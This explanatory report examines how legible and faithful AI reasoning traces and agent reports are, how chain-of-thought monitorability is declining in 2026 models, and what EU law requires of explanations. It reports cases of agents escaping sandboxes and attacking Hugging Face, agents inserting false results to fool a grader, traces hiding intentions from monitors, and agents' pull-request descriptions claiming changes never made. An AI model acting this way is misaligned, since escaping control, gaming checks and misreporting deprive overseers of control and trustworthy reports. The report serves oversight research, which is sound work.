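| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

These scores are high, but a small shortfall can involve many traces. Each lost point takes 25 percentage points off a single trace. If no trace lost more than one point, the share of Qwen3's traces that lost one was

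(100 − 97.3) ÷ 25 ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. With Flash as the grader, the same calculation gives about one in four. Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between models mostly negligible, but for Qwen3 the choice of grader clearly matters.

The researchers tested the grader by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense at least halved the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered coverage. This shows that the grader can detect such damage, but not that it fails to follow a trace where a person would. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models because the researchers needed access to the raw traces.

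### What readers thought of DeepSeek-R1

People found DeepSeek-R1's traces much harder to read than you would expect from its figure of 99.2%. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace for questions about which events happened at the same time: R1's own traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and short correct traces that a simple program had assembled from the facts.

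The researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind and measured their accuracy. They also showed each kind to 25 people, who read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. (The paper gives the total number of participants as 100 in one place and 125 in another.)

| Kind of trace | Accuracy of models trained on it | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own | Highest for three of the four models | 3.46 | 4.65 |
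| Summary of R1's | In between | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of R1's | In between | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Assembled by a program | Among the lowest | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People therefore gave their lowest ratings to the text that helped models most. The paper calls the ratings medians, but they are probably averages, since 25 whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46.

The two studies used different questions and may also have measured different things. Emmons and colleagues deliberately didn't penalize wordiness or wrong turns, as long as a reader could follow them. A person can understand every sentence of a long trace and still lose track of the argument. But Bhambri and colleagues measured only readers' impressions, so nobody knows how many errors those readers would have caught.

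Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used weaker models as readers instead of people. They studied 84,000 traces from 12 models and found that the traces of the best-performing models helped the weaker readers least. Weak models may misunderstand traces differently from people, but the result is some reason to expect traces to get harder to follow as models improve.

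### Gibberish from a faulty setup

The best-known evidence of unreadable traces is much weaker than it first appeared. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that R1's reasoning often became nonsensical on 100 difficult science questions. One trace about a chemistry problem contains "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

R1 is an open model, so many companies host it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspected that Targon, the host used in the study, had set the model up badly, and reran the experiment with the same code and questions on another host, Novita. GPT-4o graded the traces in both cases, giving higher scores to less legible text.

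| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1 was both more accurate and more legible on Novita than on Targon, so the nonsense is more likely to have come from a fault at Targon than from R1's normal reasoning. The paper's author, who posts as Jozdien, accepted this and wrote that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien also said the grader had inflated some scores for text that was hard to follow but legible.

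The rerun covered only R1, though the paper had also reported odd text from other models. Still, anyone who studies an open model's traces should first check that the model performs as well as expected on their hardware.

### Where does odd wording come from?

The evidence about OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, has held up better. o3's traces include phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online post about such wording, one study found "overshadow" in o3's traces up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. There are three main explanations for why a model might write like this.

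One explanation for odd wording is that it is a useful shorthand, which a model might develop if developers penalize long traces. The post examines this idea with DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and spaces as the trace went on, and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

But these abbreviations didn't save tokens. The model processes "Dog" as one token and "Dg" as two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The post concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes in its training text. The model's occasional Chinese supports this, because it contains the kind of spelling mistakes people make when they type Chinese by sound.

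Another possible explanation is that odd wording is left over from training. If nothing rewards a model for keeping to normal usage, its wording may drift, and a later model trained on its traces may pick up the same wording. A commenter who had worked on the o3 study said that most of the repeated words came from o3's safety training, and that the traces had fewer repetitions before that stage but already used some words with new meanings.

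The third account is that the odd text does nothing to help the model reach its answer. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes experiments that produced such text in small models distilled from R1. One model, trained with a high randomness setting, wrote more and more stray words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy on school mathematics held steady or rose. It still wrote the steps it needed for the answer in plain language between the stray words.

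The same researchers tried to produce a useful shorthand by rewarding short traces, but failed. In one run, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the traces were still mostly legible. A commenter reported that rewarding a small Qwen model for traces of about 1,000 tokens, longer than it tended to write, led to vague and barely grammatical filler.

These accounts can overlap, because a leftover habit may or may not serve a purpose. A model might even learn to use stray words because they are already there. Finding out where the wording came from would require different tests from finding out what it does.

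| Test | If the odd text is useful | If it does no work |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it and let the model continue | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Replace it with plain wording of the same meaning | Accuracy stays the same, unless the exact words matter | Accuracy stays the same |
| Have the model reason only in plain language | It needs more tokens or makes more mistakes | It does at least as well |

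Jozdien and nostalgebraist disagreed partly because deleting the text and requiring plain language test different things. Odd text could be better than no text at that point and still be worse than plain English. To find out where the wording came from, a developer could check copies of the model saved at different stages of training to see when the words first appeared, but outsiders can't do this for o3.

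### Readable but unfaithful

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in the same way as the loan explanation that cited income instead of the postcode. If a researcher repeats a question and adds that a professor favours answer C, the model may switch from B to C and give sensible reasons without mentioning the professor.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies on open models, one of which used hints from an authority. A monitor, a system that checks a model's behaviour, could tell which answers the hints had changed. But seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor was therefore useful even though nobody could confirm how the hints had worked.

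The other case study, on security flaws in code, had the opposite result. The researchers found relevant information inside the models and showed that it influenced their behavior. Yet a monitor given the correct answer for comparison did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict. Neither study proves that a particular trace was unfaithful, but together they show that a trace can be useful to a monitor without being faithful, and that knowing what happens inside a model doesn't make it easy to monitor.

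Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest legibility of the five models Emmons and colleagues scored, but some of its traces argued for one answer before the model gave a completely different one. A supervisor who read only one of those traces would have mispredicted the model's answer.

### Why not train the trace to look good?

If developers reward clear, well-behaved traces, the traces may become less informative. Suppose a grader lowers an agent's reward whenever its chain of thought contains "I'll switch off the failing test." The agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the test on or by switching it off without writing about it, and the grader can't tell which it did. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing particular content can teach models to hide bad intentions without changing what they do.

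Rewarding the style of a chain of thought seems safer than penalizing its content, but a grader may still mark down an honest admission, as with rubrics for reports. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on the paper's legibility and coverage scores, because developers can no longer rely on a score as a warning once a model has learned to raise it.

Tidy chains of thought are hard to interpret. Claude's read like ordinary English, and commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about why. Some think the model started from good examples. Others suspect the training, because graders at Anthropic accidentally saw the chain of thought during part of it for several recent models. If so, Claude may write clearly partly to please the grader, and readers can't tell from the text whether it does.

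Bhambri and colleagues recommend leaving the trace for the model and writing a separate explanation for people, much as Kim and Lee's translator did with its solver's working. The explanation can then be short and clear without any pressure to make the trace readable. But the explanation may leave out a sentence that a supervisor needs, so someone still has to be able to inspect the original trace.

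### Do difficult tasks force reasoning into text?

Some of these worries apply less to long problems. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Emmons and colleagues therefore tested difficult questions, reasoning that the chain of thought is then a necessary part of the computation. On an easy question, the model may settle on an answer at once and make up reasons afterwards.

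If this is right, a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing much of it in the trace. That is reassuring about long schemes, but less so about the refund report, because an agent could leave out a disabled test without much reasoning and so without writing down why.

The argument may also apply to fewer tasks as models improve, because a task that needs written reasoning today may not need it in a better model. A different design could speed this up. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes the reported use of a "looped" design in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. A looped model runs text through the same layers several times, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed that Astra uses this design.

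The experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra itself than about the example it would set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that even if OpenAI goes no further in this direction, "others might". Even if a model needs to write something down, it might not use plain English.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and has more control over what it writes there. The system card (the longer safety report released with a model), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which the chain of thought contains such information about the model's misbehaviour.

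The decline in Astra's monitorability sounds more like a loss of coverage than of legibility, since the traces may be clear about everything they include. Shorter output doesn't fully explain the decline, because monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths", according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

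Control over the trace matters because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either. Earlier models were bad at this. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", and it complied only 5% of the time. Davies and Bearman collected what the three leading American developers have since reported:

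| Model | Monitoring through the chain of thought | Control over the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | A "substantial decrease" in monitorability | Substantially higher than in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Similar concerns about Mythos-class models | Slightly higher than in Claude Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | "more challenging compared to past models" | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length |

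Anthropic's published scores for unfaithful thinking show that the problem persists, though its more powerful models score better. Google says that Argon's traces are still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overreact. It found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's ordinary-looking text. It says the findings come largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, which it sometimes did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

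A model can raise fewer flags and still have more undetected problems. In an invented example, an older model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 jobs and a monitor catches 90% of them, so it flags nine and misses one. A newer model misbehaves in only 5 of 1,000, but the monitor catches 60%, so it flags three and misses two. If the monitor that raised the flags for Astra relied on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could explain some of the drop in flags.

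Outsiders can't easily settle such questions, because each company uses its own tests and controls access to the raw traces. Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified outsiders that access and to publish a legibility score from 0 to 4, assigned by a model whose grading has been compared with people's. Google already reports something similar. But Argon became harder to monitor while its traces stayed legible, so this score alone would have shown almost no change.

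## What does unclear writing cost those who supervise AI agents?

Most people who supervise an agent read a few short texts it writes about its work, rather than its chain of thought, and then decide whether to let it continue or whether to accept the result. An agent might run 200 commands in three hours and report on them in six sentences. The supervisor can usually open the full record, but if she read all of it every time, using an agent would save her little time.

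### Four texts and the decisions that rest on them

An agent may propose a plan before it starts, and may ask for permission to take a risky step, such as deleting data, while it works. It describes any code changes it makes, and at the end it reports on the whole job. Unclear wording at any of these points can cause a bad decision, as in these invented examples from the online shop.

| Text | What the agent writes | What it means | What the supervisor may do |
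|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Normalize refund states first." | Relabel 12,000 old refund records. | Approve it, thinking that only new refunds will change |
| Request for permission | "Purge stale fixtures?" | Delete made-up test data that nobody uses. | Refuse, for fear of losing customers' records |
| Description of a change | "Quarantine flaky spec, misc. cleanup." | Switch off the partial-refund test and tidy some code. | Approve it as routine |
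| Final report | Four dense pages that mention the disabled test on the last one | One test no longer runs. | Approve it without reading to the end |

A needless refusal is easy to notice because the work stops and someone asks why, but a wrong approval may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

The supervisor could ask what the agent means. If that takes five minutes per report, she would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day asking about 40 reports. The more agents she supervises, the more tempting it is to approve things she hasn't understood.

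### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how people review agents' work comes from software companies, which keep records of these reviews. A programmer or agent who wants to change a shared project opens a pull request, which contains the changed code and a description. Another person normally reviews the request before the code becomes part of the project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

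| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. If the "before" shares apply to early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. People commented on more pull requests than before (65 instead of 39), but that number grew much more slowly than the total.

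The drop in review did no obvious damage. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also can't undo a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code.

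The study doesn't show that unclear writing caused any of this, because the researchers counted reviews but didn't measure how readable the descriptions were. The volume alone could explain the result, and AI-written changes were also longer than others (a median of 66 lines against 41). An approval without comment may mean that the reviewer gave up, or that the description and code were clear enough to need none.

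Public projects show a similar pattern, though AI may not be the main reason for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have depended more on who submitted the code than on whether AI wrote it. The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%.

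### Do agents describe their changes correctly?

A reviewer with little time may rely on the description alone. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents with the code. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

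"Scope" measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. "Files" measures whether the change affects the kinds of file the description mentions, and "task" measures whether the wording suits the type of work. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

If an agent writes that it added tests but changes no test files, its report scores 0.6 even with full marks for scope and task, so the method flags it. But if an agent writes "All 40 tests pass" after disabling one of them, it has mentioned tests and changed a test file, so its report could get full marks. The method can miss the kind of false report that a supervisor most needs to catch. When people checked 600 pull requests by hand, they found that the method had caught only 55% of the clear mismatches and that about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

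The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The researchers also sorted 432 partial and complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, the description was unfinished or generic. Most of these descriptions were false or incomplete, which clearer sentences wouldn't correct.

Project owners accepted 28.3% of the pull requests flagged for mismatched descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. GitHub Copilot accounts for much of that gap, so it may overstate how often reviewers notice bad descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and owners accepted only 3.4% of those. Some may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents, their figures imply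 that owners accepted about 62% of the flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest, so a mismatched description often didn't prevent approval. The reviewers may have read the code and found it good, or they may not have noticed the mismatch.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to the code changes. This suggests that most are at least about the right thing. But similarity is a weak test of truth, because "I skipped one test" and "I skipped no tests" are very similar sentences. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that developers train agents to describe a change as a whole, including its purpose, rather than just combine the notes they made along the way. That would help a reviewer who hasn't followed the work.

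### The Hugging Face incident as a reading problem

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To find out what happened and why, people had to read what the agents wrote.

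In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they did this. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million message-board entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need

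1,300 × 750,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 4.1 million minutes

or about 34 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided:

1. Simple text searches sorted the entries into files, questions, results and other types.
2. Sol went through all the transcripts looking for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. It listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
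3. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, then wrote reports on what they had found.
4. The investigators read selected messages and passages themselves and checked what they could.

They also needed to know whether they had the right transcripts. On the third visit, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent search for the author of each. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. The same kind of check on the second visit had shown that their transcripts at the time covered only a minority of the attack-related activity.

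### What the investigators couldn't understand

Many messages made little sense on their own. One of the first asked for help with "NO_CONSUMER", which meant the bug in the agent's task produced output that no other part of the program used. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The investigators had to reconstruct the background the agents shared from the transcripts.

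They also first took the name "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. They still don't know what "binding the forge" means in another passage. When they paraphrased the agents' reasoning for publication, they put angle brackets around the parts they weren't sure they had understood.

None of this requires an intention to hide anything. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But in at least 96 transcripts, agents had inserted false command results to test ways of fooling an automated grader. Sol missed these in a general search for deception, and found them only after the investigators had come across some examples and asked it to look for tampering.

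The Sol agents' reports created a second reading problem. They ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand, and often didn't emphasize the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis on some questions, including how the agents had organized themselves into teams.

Some reports were also wrong. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also Sol, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

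They believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no one could have done the work in six days without AI. Their conclusions therefore depend partly on text they couldn't fully check. They also don't know why so many agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, or whether any agent falsified its record more skilfully than in the tests they found.

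### Warnings that people had already read

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a system failure on 4 July, OpenAI investigated again and took the affected system offline. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

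The responders understood enough to identify the message board, but the people who could have kept the tests shut down didn't learn how important it was. A clearer transcript wouldn't have solved that, and nothing in this account suggests that obscure AI writing caused the delay.

OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning, actions and final answers from millions of past training and test runs, using what it calls its "latest research techniques". In October, Karpathy wrote that people were still doing the "archeology" of the incident. According to Business Today, he warned that when thousands of agents work on a complex project, they can produce more than people can review and understand.

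### 722 manuscripts and what a checked proof leaves out

Karpathy's other example was mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Karpathy thinks mathematicians may be "poring over" them for a while. This is an AI researcher's guess, since mathematicians have had almost no time to say what reading the manuscripts is like.

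Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A reader can know that these arguments are valid without following them, which is a great advantage with 722 manuscripts to get through. The Next Web reports that OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

But a checked proof may not explain why a result is true. A simple example is the rule

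(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

In the proof assistant Lean, the proof that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² can be a single command, "ring", which applies the standard rules of algebra. Lean confirms the result, but a student who reads the proof doesn't learn why it is true. She would learn more from a drawing of a square with sides of length a + b, divided into two smaller squares and two equal rectangles.

Mathematicians discussed whether a correct proof is enough long before language models existed. In 1976, Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over their proof had less to do with doubts about its correctness than with a desire to understand it. A checked proof may satisfy someone who only wants to use the theorem,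 but applying its method to a new problem requires understanding the idea behind it.

A person also has to read the statement of the theorem, because the program checks only that the proof fits the statement. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which don't include negative numbers. The familiar rule a − b + b = a then fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3. A reader who doesn't know this could misunderstand what a theorem claims, even when its proof is correct.

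Software tests have the same limitation. A program can confirm that all 40 tests passed, but someone still has to know whether those tests cover partial refunds.

### Would clearer writing make AI safer?

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* argues that clearer writing would improve safety by helping people oversee AI, letting them stay involved for longer, and making dishonesty easier to recognise.

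The argument about oversight is that as AI systems become harder to understand, people will depend on models to explain what other models have done. The Hugging Face investigation already depended on models in this way, and clearer reports from the Sol agents would have saved the investigators time they badly needed. But clearer writing wouldn't have corrected Sol's sympathy for the agents it was reading about, and a fluent report that presented the malicious code change as harmless might have been more convincing than a clumsy one.

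The added persuasiveness is probably most dangerous when readers can't check the claims. A clear report is therefore much more useful to an investigator if each claim links to the transcript passage that supports it.

The argument about staying involved concerns "handoff", the point at which people give up control of a kind of work because their supervision has become the bottleneck. If people could understand reports faster, they could keep up for longer. How much longer depends on how fast the work grows. If the load on each reviewer doubles every 12 months, roughly as it did in the study by He and colleagues, and clearer writing makes reviews *k* times as fast, then

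delay = 12 × log₂(*k*) months

Halving the time a whole review takes would gain a year. But a reviewer also has to read the code. If reading the description takes a quarter of her time and clearer writing halves that, the review still takes 87.5% as long as before. Then *k* is 1 ÷ 0.875, or about 1.14, and the delay is just over two months. Clear writing would gain much more time if it let her safely skip most of the code, but that requires descriptions she can trust.

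The post also raises the objection that people would delegate more work to models that explain themselves well. Suppose a supervisor reads 100 reports a week, five of which hide a serious fault, and she catches three of the five. If clearer writing lets her employer give her 200 reports, ten will hide a fault, and she would have to catch eight to miss no more than two, as before. Clearer writing might help her do that, but an employer who counts only finished work wouldn't know whether it had.

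The argument about dishonesty, that bad writing is no excuse for a model that writes well, is sound but limited. To see its limits, suppose that 135 reports have misled their readers, and that better writing removes most of the cases caused by wording.

| Why the report was misleading | Before | With clearer writing |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording | 90 | 5 |
| Honest mistake about the facts | 35 | 35 |
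| Dishonesty | 10 | 10 |
| Share due to dishonesty | 7% | 20% |

A misleading report is now almost three times as likely to be dishonest, which could justify an investigation, but most misleading reports are still honest mistakes. The post groups honest mistakes with dishonesty under "truthfulness", along with cases where a model neglects to look something up. Its argument is therefore stronger for untruthfulness in general than for deliberate lies.

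The table also depends on the supervisor knowing which reports misled her. If confusing or contradictory writing used to make her suspicious of dishonest reports, better writing would remove that clue. She would then have stronger evidence of dishonesty in the reports she caught, but might catch fewer of them.

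## What do laws and developers' own rules demand?

The owner of the online shop can decide how well her staff must understand an agent's reports. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan has less freedom, at least in the European Union (EU), where the law requires some texts about AI systems to be comprehensible to particular readers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their models should behave, including aims for clear writing. None of these rules sets a level of understanding that readers must reach.

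### Instructions and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches heavy duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems for recruitment, border control and credit scoring. A coding agent that fixes an online shop would not normally be on the list. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

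The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the law's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, anything known to reduce that accuracy, and the risks of using the system. Where appropriate, they must also report how well it works for particular groups of people.

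These requirements cover both clarity and truth, but they apply only to the manual. For the system's output, Article 13 requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret it and use it appropriately. A bank could receive an excellent manual with a system that writes "Thin file, utilisation breach" for every second applicant. That might be acceptable if the manual explains that "thin file" means a short credit history.

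The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
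- stop the system safely.

This is a duty to make good oversight possible, and a provider could meet it even if the bank's reviewers accept nearly all of the system's outputs. A warning in the manual may make reviewers aware of automation bias, but that doesn't ensure they will catch a wrong answer. The provider also doesn't control how many cases the bank gives each reviewer.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can easily check whether two people confirmed a match, but Article 14 provides no similar measure of whether they understood what they confirmed.

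Legibility also depends on the reader's training, and the EU has relaxed its rules on this. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, now requires them only to take measures that support this knowledge. Article 26 of the Act still separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent and trained people.

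### Explanations for the people affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and no other EU law already provides the right.

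The Omnibus postponed much of this because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the dates changed as follows:

| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

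Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that introduces its system in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't mention Article 86, so a refused applicant can't be sure she can use it before December 2027.

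### Plain language in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, already covers many of these cases. Article 12 requires organisations to tell people about the use of their personal data in a concise and intelligible form, "using clear and plain language". Article 15 also lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

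In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what such information has to achieve. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

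An expert appointed by an Austrian court listed what CK needed to understand and check her score: her data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over 12 months. The court feared that companies could give people false explanations if people had no way to verify them.

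The Court of Justice (CJEU) required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that would let CK understand which of her data the company had used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise or intelligible explanation. By the same reasoning, a bank that sent an applicant 40 pages of a model's chain of thought probably wouldn't meet the requirement either.

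The ruling thus requires explanations to be faithful as well as legible. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This lets a specialist check material that the customer can't see.

The Court also suggested telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data. Such an explanation can be short and still show what decided the outcome.

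### One refused loan, two readers

Suppose a bank adds up points for income, payment record and postcode, and lends to anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant scores 570.

| Change to her data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the next band up | 590 | Refused |
| No missed payment last year | 610 | Approved |
| A different postcode | 610 | Approved |

If the bank wrote that her income was too low, she might work longer hours and apply again, only to get another refusal. If it mentioned just the missed payment, the letter would be true, but she wouldn't know that her postcode had also made the difference and that she might have grounds to complain of discrimination. A better letter would be:

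> We refused your loan because your credit score was 570 and we require 600. We based the score on your income, your payment record and your postcode. You would have scored 610 if you had not missed a payment in March, or if you had lived in certain other areas. If our information is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

This letter doesn't give the bank's reviewer enough information to decide whether to override the score. The two readers have different jobs:

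| | Reviewer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to make | Whether to follow the score | Whether to accept the refusal or challenge it |
| Her data | Where each item came from and how reliable it is | What the bank used, so that she can correct it |
| The score | The points for each factor, and how often people with 570 points repay | What would have changed the result |
| The system | When it is less accurate, and for whom | What part it played in the decision |

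A single text for both the applicant and the reviewer would either overwhelm the applicant with error rates or omit error rates the reviewer needs. Each reader also knows things the other doesn't. The applicant may know that she made the March payment on time, while the reviewer may know that the system often underrates people who have recently moved.

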